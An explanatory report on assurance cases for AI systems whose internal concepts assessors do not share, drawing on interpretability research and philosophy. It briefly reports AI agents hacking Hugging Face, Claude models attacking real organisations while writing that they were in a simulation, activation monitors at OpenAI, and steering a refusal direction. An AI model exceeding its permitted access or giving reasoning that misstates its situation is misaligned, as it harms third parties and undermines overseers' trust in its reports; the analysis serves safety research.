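# Assuring an AI system whose explanatory framework humans do not share

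## Assurance cases, and the problem of unshared concepts

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The assessor is the person or body that must decide whether the case justifies using the system. Assessors can judge a case for a reactor or a set of brakes, though it is hard work, because they know what heat and pressure are. They may be unable to judge one for an AI system whose behaviour depends on concepts they do not have.

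Suppose a company has trained an AI system to control switching on a regional power grid. In two years of trials, it has kept the supply steady through several bad storms. The company's engineers can see that before each decision the system computes a certain quantity from thousands of sensor readings, and when they alter that quantity by hand, the decision changes. They do not know what the quantity is, except that it is not voltage, load, line temperature or any combination of these that power engineers have a name for. A regulator asks why the system will keep working well in a winter unlike those in the trials. A truthful answer would begin "because it keeps this quantity low", but the regulator cannot tell whether that is a good reason.

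### The parts of a case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a much-cited definition from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. Specifying the application and environment matters because brakes that are safe on a family car may be useless on a loaded lorry.

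In that family car, the pedal pushes fluid through two separate circuits, each of which works the brakes on one front wheel and the opposite rear wheel. The *claim* at the top of the case might be that the driver will lose all braking on fewer than one journey in ten million (the figures here are invented). The *evidence* is the engineers' workshop and test-track results, including a count of how often a single circuit leaks, say on one journey in ten thousand. Nobody has driven enough test journeys to check the claim directly, so the case needs an *argument* that connects the evidence to the claim. The circuits share no fluid, so a leak in one leaves the other full. If the two circuits fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same journey is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a hundred million, well below the claimed limit. The argument also rests on *assumptions* that the engineers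 state but do not prove, such as that owners change the fluid on schedule and do not overload the car.

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Suppose the assessor sees from the drawings that both brake pipes run close to the exhaust. After a long climb with a trailer, the heat could boil the fluid in both pipes. Pressing the pedal would then compress the vapour instead of slowing the car. If this happens on one journey in a million, the chance of losing all braking is about a hundred times the calculated figure and ten times the target. The multiplication was correct, but the two failures were not independent. The company can move a pipe, or fit a heat shield and measure the temperature behind it, and then record why the doubt no longer applies.

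The assessor found this fault by thinking through the mechanism rather than by testing, which required her to understand the concepts used in the argument. A test programme might have run for years without exposing the fault.

A safety case can also lack an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published framework for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to explain why that evidence is enough. An assessor can accept or reject such a claim but has no intermediate step to examine.

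Usually the developer or operator writes the assurance case and a regulator judges it. As Habli and colleagues recount, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries followed, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators had been writing detailed rules, which tended to lag behind the technology. Under safety cases, they set goals, and the firms, which knew their systems best, worked out how to meet them and argued that they had done so. The regulator therefore relies on the firm's reasons and must be able to follow them.

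Assurance cases have critics even where everyone can follow the reasoning. A case can become a paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted by the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, also report the objection that there is no robust evidence that they are effective as a form of regulation, and acknowledge that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

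### Safety cases for frontier AI

Such cases have only recently been proposed for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It sorted the possible arguments into four categories, the simplest being that the system is totally unable to cause one. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in the same year, and Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

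Much of the work that followed consists of sketches and templates. One example is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which concerns an AI agent that learns honesty through debate, a kind of training in which AI systems argue against each other. The argument rests on four claims: that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game implies being mostly honest, that the agent will not become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Most of the evidence is still missing, and the sketch lists open research problems that must be solved before the argument becomes compelling.

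Practice changed in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's successful actions earn a reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and conceded that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

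So far, the people who judge these cases mostly work inside the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the September guidelines would put each case before several senior managers, any of whom could veto the training run. This is a real check, but a weaker one than a nuclear operator faces from a regulator. That may change, as *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, mentions a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a joint standards body by early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. They left open who would enforce this. They also argued that even a fully aligned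 system, one that does what people intend, could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

Feakins and colleagues have a deeper complaint, that frontier cases rely on tests of the finished product. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to decisions throughout its design that made a crash unlikely, not just to the absence of crashes in testing. The complaint is fair, and AI developers could record and defend many more of their decisions than they do, but nobody chose some of the properties that matter most in a neural network.

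### What engineers can see inside a neural network

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. It turns its input, such as a sentence or a set of sensor readings, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using multipliers called *weights*, which stay the same for every input, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*, and they change with the input. Engineers who have the network on their own machines can record every activation, so in one sense they can see everything it does.

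It is hard to know what the numbers stand for, because a trained network does not come with labelled drawings of its parts, as a car's braking system does. Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's score on its task. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the layers and the score, but not which distinctions the network learns to draw in turning input into output. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly calls AI "grown more than designed" and compares the study of its insides to neuroscience, which can explain small mechanisms but cannot fully describe how the whole works.

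Researchers have still learned to find some of the parts. They look for a *representation*, which is an internal pattern that tracks something across inputs and that the system uses in its computation. Single neurons (single numbers in the list) are often poor candidates, because one neuron will respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human. Patterns across many neurons work better, and the simplest is a direction, a particular weighted mixture of the activations.

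The survey describes an experiment by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that shows how this works. The researchers took one set of requests that a chatbot refuses and another that it carries out, and recorded the activations at a chosen layer as a list of numbers *h* for each request. They averaged *h* over the refused requests and subtracted the average over the others. The result is a direction *r* that points, roughly, from complying towards refusing. For a new request, multiplying *h* and *r* entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how far the activations lie in the direction of refusal.

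With a cut-off added, that score works as a simple *probe*, a classifier that reads activations. More often, researchers train a probe on labelled examples to find the weighting that best separates them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a use outside research, a monitoring system at OpenAI in which classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI says the system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

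A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. You can tell from the warmth of a car's bonnet whether the engine has been running, but the engine doesn't use that warmth. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers *intervene* by changing the activations while the network is running and watching the output. In the refusal experiment, they replaced *h* with *h* + α*r*, where α sets the size of the change. This strongly affected the chatbot's tendency to refuse, so the direction *r* influences refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding much more, because other structures in the same network may also drive refusal, the change may disturb things besides refusal, and a direction that works for one model or task may fail for another.

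Somebody had to sort the requests into two groups before doing the arithmetic, which was easy because people can recognize a refusal. The engineers at the power company could not sort examples this way for their quantity, because they do not know what it represents. They found it by noticing that it affected the decisions. The survey's definition of a concept includes such cases. It defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts and that "need not admit a natural human description". It adds that most research focuses on concepts people readily understand, and that the others remain underexplored.

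### The problem as an argument

In this report, an *unshared concept* is a distinction that the system uses but its assessors currently lack. Such concepts make the system difficult to assure.

1. To justify using a system, an assurance case must show why the system will behave acceptably in the stated use.
2. For some AI systems, the reasons lie at least partly in unshared concepts.
3. An assessor cannot judge reasons that lie in concepts she does not have.
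4. So, for those systems, the assessor cannot judge the case.

The first premise depends on the word "why". Two years of steady supply show that the grid controller has behaved well in the conditions it met, but the case has to cover conditions it has not met. For the car, the independence of the two circuits justified the inference from tested journeys to untested ones, and the assessor could challenge that inference because she understood it. For the grid controller, the corresponding inference relies on the unnamed quantity. She can read the sentence "the system keeps this quantity low", and she can confirm by intervention that the quantity matters. But she does not know what sort of thing would affect it, so she cannot ask, as she did about the exhaust, what ordinary circumstance might push it the wrong way unnoticed.

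The concepts covered by the second premise range from those people could learn in a week to those they perhaps could never be taught. The third premise depends on the assumption that judging a case requires a good deal of understanding, but how much it requires is open to dispute.

The conclusion is about the assessor's position and leaves open whether the system is dangerous. The grid controller may be safer than any that human engineers have designed. But if it were going to fail in the first hard frost, the regulator could have the same trial records and unexplained quantity. She would have to refuse the licence or find evidence she could weigh without understanding the quantity.

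## What it means for concepts to be unshared

The regulator's difficulty depends on why she lacks the concept. The definition of "unshared" covers both concepts that an engineer could explain to her in an afternoon and concepts that nobody could ever explain, so it needs to be subdivided.

### Machine concepts and human concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the simplest account of unshared concepts in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write C_M for the concepts a machine can understand and C_H for the concepts its human interpreter can understand. If C_M is inside C_H, the human already has every concept the machine computes with. Otherwise, the unshared concepts are those in C_M but not in C_H, written C_M \ C_H. A human could acquire some of these with effort or a good explanation. A smaller set within C_M \ C_H, called C_A, contains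 the *alien concepts*, which affect what the machine computes but which humans cannot come to understand.

C_H is specific to a person and a time. A physicist's C_H includes entropy, while a lawyer's may not, though she could learn the concept. So a concept can be shared with one assessor but not with her colleague. By contrast, no amount of teaching is supposed to move a concept out of C_A.

Not every number inside a network is a concept. Following Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a representation to carry information about a property, be used by the network, and be capable of misrepresenting. To test the last condition, researchers can copy activations from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it. The network should then become more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property. The tests for information and misrepresentation require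 someone to say what the property is. Nobody can do that for the grid controller, so the engineers have evidence only that the network uses the representation.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same division in *Xeno-Interpretability*. M is the set of distinctions that a given model represents and uses, H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have, and X is the rest of M. They call the members of X *xeno-representations*. Their division leaves out human concepts that the model does not use. X is better read as their version of C_M \ C_H than as the set of alien concepts, C_A. They introduce its members as distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, but they also hope that people will eventually understand some of them, and nobody could hope for that with a member of C_A.

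Their most useful idea is to separate designation from interpretation. Designating an internal structure means picking it out reliably, by its coordinates or by a procedure that finds it again, while interpreting it means saying in human concepts what it represents. The refusal direction in a chatbot has both, but the grid controller's quantity has only a designation. Engineers can locate, measure and alter it, and they could discuss "quantity 7" with the regulator without anyone knowing what it represents.

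### Four grades

These sets do not show how far out of reach a concept is. It helps to distinguish four grades.

1. *Unnamed.* People can already think the concept but have no word for it. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian speakers must choose between a word for lighter blue and a word for darker blue, where English speakers just say "blue". English speakers can still see the difference.
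2. *Learnable.* People would need new ideas first, and could acquire them with effort. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a fellowship essay, imagines a physicist turning up in the year 500 with a load of electronics. Explaining how it works would be very hard, though physicists do learn it, and they start out knowing no more than anyone in the year 500 did.
3. *Unwieldy.* Somebody could state exactly when the concept applies, but only at a length that nobody could take in. Imagine a rule for sorting seeds that has forty million exceptions, with no pattern among them.
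4. *Untranslatable.* No account, long or short, would let a person reason with the concept.

An alien concept is an untranslatable one that affects behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say "effectively untranslatable", which might also cover concepts that are merely unwieldy. The distinction matters because people can still check an unwieldy concept. In the seed rule, for example, a botanist could check any single line, and a computer could search all forty million lines for one that lets a poisonous seed through.

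### Four problems that look similar

A system can be opaque, in that nobody knows how it produces its outputs, even if it uses only concepts that humans share. Suppose the grid controller worked entirely from load and line temperature, but the engineers had not found where it represented them. The regulator would understand the controller just as little, but a better probe would fix that. In the actual example, the engineers have already found the quantity and still do not know what it is.

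New facts are different from new concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes an *ontic shift*, such as coming to believe that a dog called Fido exists, from an *ontological shift*, such as deciding that there are no such things as dogs or that matter has a quite different basic structure. If the controller found that a particular transformer fails in fog, the regulator might not have known this but would understand it at once. Pierucci and colleagues likewise set aside research ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once they hear them.

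A system may also give a false account of reasons that people would understand. Pierucci and colleagues discuss a 2026 Anthropic investigation into cybersecurity exercises that went wrong. The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up let them reach real organisations' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making the truth clearer did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. This is a serious problem for an assessor, but people understand what a simulation is, so the case is not evidence of a xeno-representation, as Pierucci and colleagues themselves say.

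Finally, a system can have bad goals even if it uses exactly the same concepts as people. The stock example is an AI that turns everything into paperclips, a goal people understand but do not share. Unshared concepts can still affect a system's goals, because those goals refer to things in its picture of the world. The essay raises the possibility that a system with sound safety properties undergoes an ontological shift, after which its picture of the world no longer includes human beings as a kind of thing, and then does something catastrophic.

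### Adding by turning round a circle

The clearest real case of a translated concept comes from a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the networks behind chatbots, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 should give 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest, until after about 10,000 passes through the data it became almost perfect on those too. Nobody had given the network a method, but the researchers were able to work out the one it had learned from its weights.

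The network treats each number as a turn. It converts *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and stores the angle as a cosine and a sine. Turning by *a* and then by *b* is the same as turning by *a* + *b*, and the network computes the result with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

A similar identity gives the sine. For each possible answer *c*, the network then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder. Sums of 113 or more need no separate step, because subtracting 113 changes the angle by a whole number of full turns and leaves the cosine the same.

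With only one value of *k*, this would be fragile. At *k* = 14, a wrong answer eight places from the right one scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

To check this account, the researchers removed the five values, which they call frequencies, and performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, performance improved slightly.

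Mathematicians already had every idea in this method for modular addition, so for them the concept was only unnamed. Nanda and colleagues called the method Fourier multiplication, and others later called it the Clock, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. For someone who doesn't know what a cosine is, the concept was learnable. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the main idea by describing numbers as rotations that the network carries out one after another. So both whether a concept is unshared and its grade can depend on the assessor. A translation may not last, because different training settings can produce networks that do the same sums by a different mechanism, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also reports.

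Networks that learned multiplication with remainders did it by adding exponents, but the analysis that had worked for addition obscured this. It showed every frequency at once, which made the method look less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the problem to the analysis. Remainders after division by 7 provide a small example. The powers of 3, from 3¹ to 3⁶, leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 matches a power of 3. Multiplying 2 (which matches 3²) by 6 (which matches 3³) therefore means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 12. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by size, they found only a few frequencies, as in addition.

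An assessor who had looked at that network a few years earlier might well have called its concepts unwieldy or worse, even though people could have learned them with mathematics that already existed. A failure to interpret something is therefore weak evidence that nobody can. However, these researchers knew that the task was multiplication, which told them where to look for a better tool, and the engineers at the power company have no such hint.

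### Patterns in photographs that people cannot see

An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that no person notices, and an image classifier will confidently label it a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that such alterations exploit real regularities in photographs, which networks learn and people do not see.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a *feature* as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. Let the label *y* be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The feature is *useful* if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so that it tends to point towards the right label. It is *robust* if it stays useful after the worst alteration an attacker is allowed to make. A useful feature that is not robust helps the classifier label ordinary photographs,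 but tiny alterations can make it point towards the wrong label.

To show that networks use features that people cannot see, researchers altered photographs imperceptibly until a trained network assigned each one to another class chosen at random, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, with dogs, ships and frogs all appearing under "cat". A new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. The visible content of the pictures labelled "cat" had nothing to do with cats, so the new network must have learned from the alterations.

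Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, but found that it does not cover every attack. They built alterations that would fool one network but not others trained the same way from different random starts. They then applied the small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Pictures altered in the ordinary way kept their false label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of the pictures whose alterations fooled only one network went back to their true label. An alteration that stops working when the picture is tilted is mostly exploiting a flaw in one set of weights, and it is not a concept of any kind because it tracks nothing in the world. Crawford and colleagues suspect that real attacks lie on a spectrum between these two kinds.

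People disagree about how foreign the remaining features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as always noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) in effect replies that some are small patterns entangled with ones people recognise, and so may be more interpretable than they look, while others are accidents of how the dataset was assembled. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the obstacle is human eyesight or an inability to grasp patterns spread across a whole image. If eyesight is the obstacle, an instrument could help, just as a camera can reveal the ultraviolet markings on flowers.

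For now these features fit the unwieldy grade best. Each has an exact statement, the function *f*, which a computer can evaluate for any photograph, but people have no shorter account that they could reason with. This classification may change, because the multiplication network also looked unwieldy until somebody reordered the numbers.

### A feature that nobody has found

No one has demonstrated an untranslatable concept in a real network, and the examples Pierucci and colleagues describe are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation; a deceptive cadence in music, where the chords seem about to come to rest and then go elsewhere; an exception that changes how a legal rule reads; a late branch that changes the result of a computer program; and a picture in which the apparent main object turns out to be part of the background. Most people would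 call this "an overturned expectation", but they suggest that the phrase may only approximate a more exact relation that the model tracks.

Suppose a feature responds to some overturned expectations but not others. Researchers could try to grade how foreign its concept is by collecting the exceptions, perhaps the punchlines of jokes. If they could predict the feature's response to new cases after a month with these examples, the concept was learnable. If they could predict it only from a list that grew with every case, the concept was at least unwieldy. It is hard to see how they could ever establish that it was untranslatable, because they might fail for a year and succeed in the next.

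Some of the other hypothetical features are much less strange. One, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share some feature of spelling. Pierucci and colleagues say that people could describe it completely, which by their own definitions ought to put it in H. They therefore use "xeno-representation" for anything from an odd spelling pattern to something that nobody could ever understand, and an assessor who hears the word should ask which is meant.

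### A formal sign that a concept is missing

An assessor would like a warning sign that a concept is missing before anyone knows what it is. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a sign and introduces it with a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat. He tracks his position by his distances from the North and South Poles, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. When he dives into the ocean, both shrink, and he cannot make sense of this until he has a third concept, depth.

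To turn the story into a test, they treat concepts as directions in a network's activations. The known concepts come from a model that has to reach its answer by way of concepts that people have labelled. The unlabelled directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many components, few of which are active at once. Any two directions have a similarity between −1 and 1. Two known concepts, *r* and *l*, and an unlabelled direction *j* are *frustrated* if

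sign of sim(*r*, *l*) ≠ sign of [sim(*r*, *j*) × sim(*l*, *j*)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that positive and negative sentiment in newspaper headlines have a similarity of −0.4, and that each has a similarity of 0.5 to some unlabelled direction. The product of the last two similarities is +0.25, which suggests that the two sentiments should go together, yet they oppose each other. The size of this product measures how strong the conflict is. The three similarities can coexist without contradiction, but someone who had only the two known concepts would not expect this combination. In this example, the unlabelled direction represents emotional intensity, which goes with strong feeling of either kind.

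The test works only if the similarities give more weight to directions that affect the answer in borderline cases. Parisini and colleagues simulated a flat world and a round one 50 times each and asked a model whether a buried treasure lay within a certain distance. The weighted measure distinguished the two worlds (p = 0.005, so chance alone would rarely produce such a difference), while ordinary geometric similarity did not (p = 0.12).

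The researchers also tried the test on real data. In one task, a model had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, and they first withheld emotional intensity from its list of concepts and then added it. In another, a model had to tell gulls from terns, and they withheld wing pattern. Both times, the two remaining concepts were more frustrated when the third was missing. The evidence is thin, with p = 0.049 in each task over ten splits of the data. More importantly, people already had the missing concepts. The experiments suggest that the test can detect when a known concept is missing from a list, but they don't show whether it could detect a concept that no human has.

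A low score would not reassure an assessor much either. In the flat-world simulations, depth still helped determine whether the treasure was in range, but it created no conflict with the two distances because it was unrelated to them. The grid controller's quantity could likewise be vital to its decisions but independent of everything that power engineers measure.

### Counting the possible distinctions

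Pierucci and colleagues also give a general argument, based on the sizes of infinite sets, that the possible distinctions inside a network outnumber the descriptions humans can give. It can be set out in five steps.

1. At any moment the network is in some internal state, which is a list of activations. Call the set of all possible states Z.
2. A property of these states separates those that have it from those that do not. So each property corresponds to a subset of Z.
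3. A description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. All such strings fit into one endless list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. So the properties that somebody could describe fit into a list as well.
4. If activations can take any real value, Z is infinite, and Cantor proved that the subsets of an infinite set do not fit into a list. Take any list of properties P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and a different state z₁, z₂, z₃ to go with each. Now form the set of those listed states that lack the property with the same number. This set disagrees with P₁ about z₁, with P₂ about z₂, and so on down the list, so it is not on the list.
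5. Therefore some properties of the network's states have no finite description.

The reasoning is sound, but it shows very little about AI. If the height of the mercury in a thermometer can be any real number, the thermometer has infinitely many states, and by the same five steps it has properties that nobody could describe, yet nobody thinks that thermometers have alien concepts. Almost all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states, and nothing the thermometer or the network does depends on them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, saying that the argument concerns possible distinctions and that only experiments can settle which ones a trained network uses.

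They also point out that step 4 fails for any network that runs on a real computer, because computers store activations to a limited precision. A single 16-bit activation has 65,536 possible values. That allows 2 to the power 65,536 properties, a number with 19,729 digits, but somebody could still state any one of them by listing the values that have it. For a layer with thousands of activations, the list could be too long for the observable universe to hold. Every such property of a real network therefore has a description, though it may be impossibly long. This lends some support to the idea of unwieldy concepts but none to the idea of untranslatable ones.

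Any distinction that a network actually uses has an exact description of limited length. The network draws the distinction by running its weights, so the weights, together with a note of where to look, are such a description. The power company could already send the regulator a description of its quantity in this form. She would then have a designation but not an interpretation, because she needs an account short enough to reason with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the view that humans can understand everything important in such systems explanatory optimism, and they offer it as a conjecture, without arguments.

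## Whether an AI system could hold concepts no human can learn

The strong principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand everything important, given plenty of time, memory devices, other tools and good, concise explanations. The weaker principle is only that people can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit the strong principle to intelligences whose implicit explanatory knowledge falls within "some explanatory complexity class". They take their model from computing, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough memory. They hope for a theory on which some intelligences can likewise understand any other in their class, an ability they call explanatory universality.

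The classes are undefined, so it is hard to say how much either principle claims. If a class included only systems that people can understand, the strong principle would be true by definition and the regulator would learn nothing from it. If it included every system a company could train, the principle would be a bold claim and perhaps false.

Even if it is true, the weak principle would not be enough for the regulator. Suppose that load and line temperature account for 98% of the variation in the grid controller's decisions, and the unnamed quantity accounts for the other 2%. People can then understand most of the controller's behaviour. But if that 2% occurs in the decisions it makes during ice storms, the regulator still has no answer to her question about winter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the weak principle for a different purpose, as a minimum condition without which they think interpretability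 research has little prospect of success. An assurance case needs something closer to the strong principle, at least for the decisions that could black out a city.

### Deutsch on universal explainers

Both principles resemble the physicist David Deutsch's claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. A forum post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes the central passage, in which Deutsch answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that human brains might be unable to understand parts of reality, just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch's argument runs roughly as follows.

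1. If something explicable lies beyond human understanding, people must lack either speed and memory or an ability of some other kind.
2. Computers, or just pencil and paper, can make up for a lack of speed and memory, because human brains can already perform every type of computation.
3. If people lacked an ability that no such aid could supply, part of the world would be inexplicable. Deutsch thinks this amounts to an appeal to the supernatural, as arbitrary as belief in Persephone.
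4. So people can understand anything that anyone can.

Deutsch also guesses that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us. If so, people could in principle learn any concept it held.

In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science journalist John Horgan objects that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This is true but does not settle the question, because natural selection did not shape people for number theory either, and they have done quite well at it. Horgan's stronger example is quantum mechanics, because people can use a theory without understanding it, and he says physicists accept this one because it works, not because it makes sense to them.

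The same gap is a problem for step 2. Several commenters on the forum post pointed out that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. With enough time, the regulator could do every multiplication in the grid controller by hand and reach the same switching decisions without learning anything more about the quantity. Another commenter replied that Deutsch never equated the two. That seems right, but it weakens his argument. If explaining takes more than computing, then step 2 needs other support, because brains might be able to carry out any computation and still be unable to explain some things.

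Step 3 is no stronger. Chimpanzees cannot learn quantum theory, but that does not make atoms supernatural. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees are not explainers, and that humans have crossed the last threshold. He concedes that there could be several levels of universality, but knows of no plausible argument that there are. This gives him a reason to doubt that further levels exist, but does not rule them out.

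Even if the argument is sound, it might not cover the concepts that worry an assessor. *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review of Deutsch's book in Physics Today, notes that for him a good explanation is hard to alter without spoiling it. The seed-sorting rule with forty million exceptions is easy to alter, since changing one exception leaves the rest as useful as before. A network could rely on such a rule, leaving the regulator with no explanation to grasp even if Deutsch is right about everything that can be explained.

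### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Some philosophers have doubted whether the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts makes sense. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, observed that people who describe exotic ways of thinking always do so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, claimed that the Hopi language contained a picture of the world incompatible with that of English, but he explained in English what Hopi sentences meant. Davidson's argument against total failure of translation starts from what would count as evidence of such a failure.

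1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate the language of one into the language of the other.
2. An observer has reason to think that some strange activity is speech only if she can credit the speakers with detailed beliefs and intentions.
3. She probably cannot do that unless she can translate their words.
4. So any evidence that she could translate none of it would also be evidence that it was not speech.

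Davidson admitted that this leaves the case obscure, because it does not explain how belief and translation are connected. He therefore added an argument about truth, which *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) reconstructs premise by premise. On this argument, an alien scheme that fits the world is true, but nobody can make sense of a language that is both true and untranslatable, so nobody can make sense of the scheme. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, the result is that no one could be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own.

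One might try to get round this by translating in steps. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how the English speakers know that the Saturnians are translating. The Saturnians may have told them so, in Saturnian, but then the English speakers should wonder whether they have understood Saturnian correctly. A company that used one AI system to interpret another's concepts would have to answer the same question.

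Davidson's observer has only the strangers' behaviour to go on, but engineers can look inside a neural network. The engineers at the power company located the quantity inside the controller and changed its decisions by altering that quantity, without translating anything. So, contrary to step 4, evidence of an internal distinction need not depend on translation.

A follower of Davidson could reply that the engineers have found a cause of the decisions but haven't shown that it is a concept. This is a good reply, because the engineers cannot run the tests for a representation that require someone to name the property it represents. Perhaps no one could ever show that an untranslatable structure was a concept. But this would do little to reassure the regulator, because the structure would still be controlling the grid.

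#### When only part of a language resists translation

An AI system is more likely to have a few concepts that people cannot understand than to have none that they can. Davidson treats this partial failure separately. He argues that an interpreter can translate a stranger's words only if she assumes that the stranger shares most of her beliefs. When one of the stranger's remarks sounds wrong, she can decide either that he has a false belief or that he means something different by his words. In Davidson's example, a companion calls a passing ketch a yawl. The companion may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use the word "yawl" for both kinds of boat. Davidson thinks that in general nothing forces the interpreter to choose one explanation over the other, so it is unclear what it would mean for part of the stranger's conceptual scheme to differ from hers.

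This shows that differences of concept and differences of belief are hard to tell apart, not that people can learn every concept an AI system uses. That difficulty is itself a problem for an assessor. Suppose the engineers guess that the controller's quantity measures strain on the grid, and the quantity shoots up one calm afternoon. Either it does measure strain and the controller has made a potentially dangerous mistake, or it measures something subtly different and the controller may be working perfectly. The regulator would want to know which before winter. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, she can have engineers run the controller on thousands of slightly different afternoons, but those runs will help only if somebody can think of the right alternative to test.

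### Minds with built-in limits

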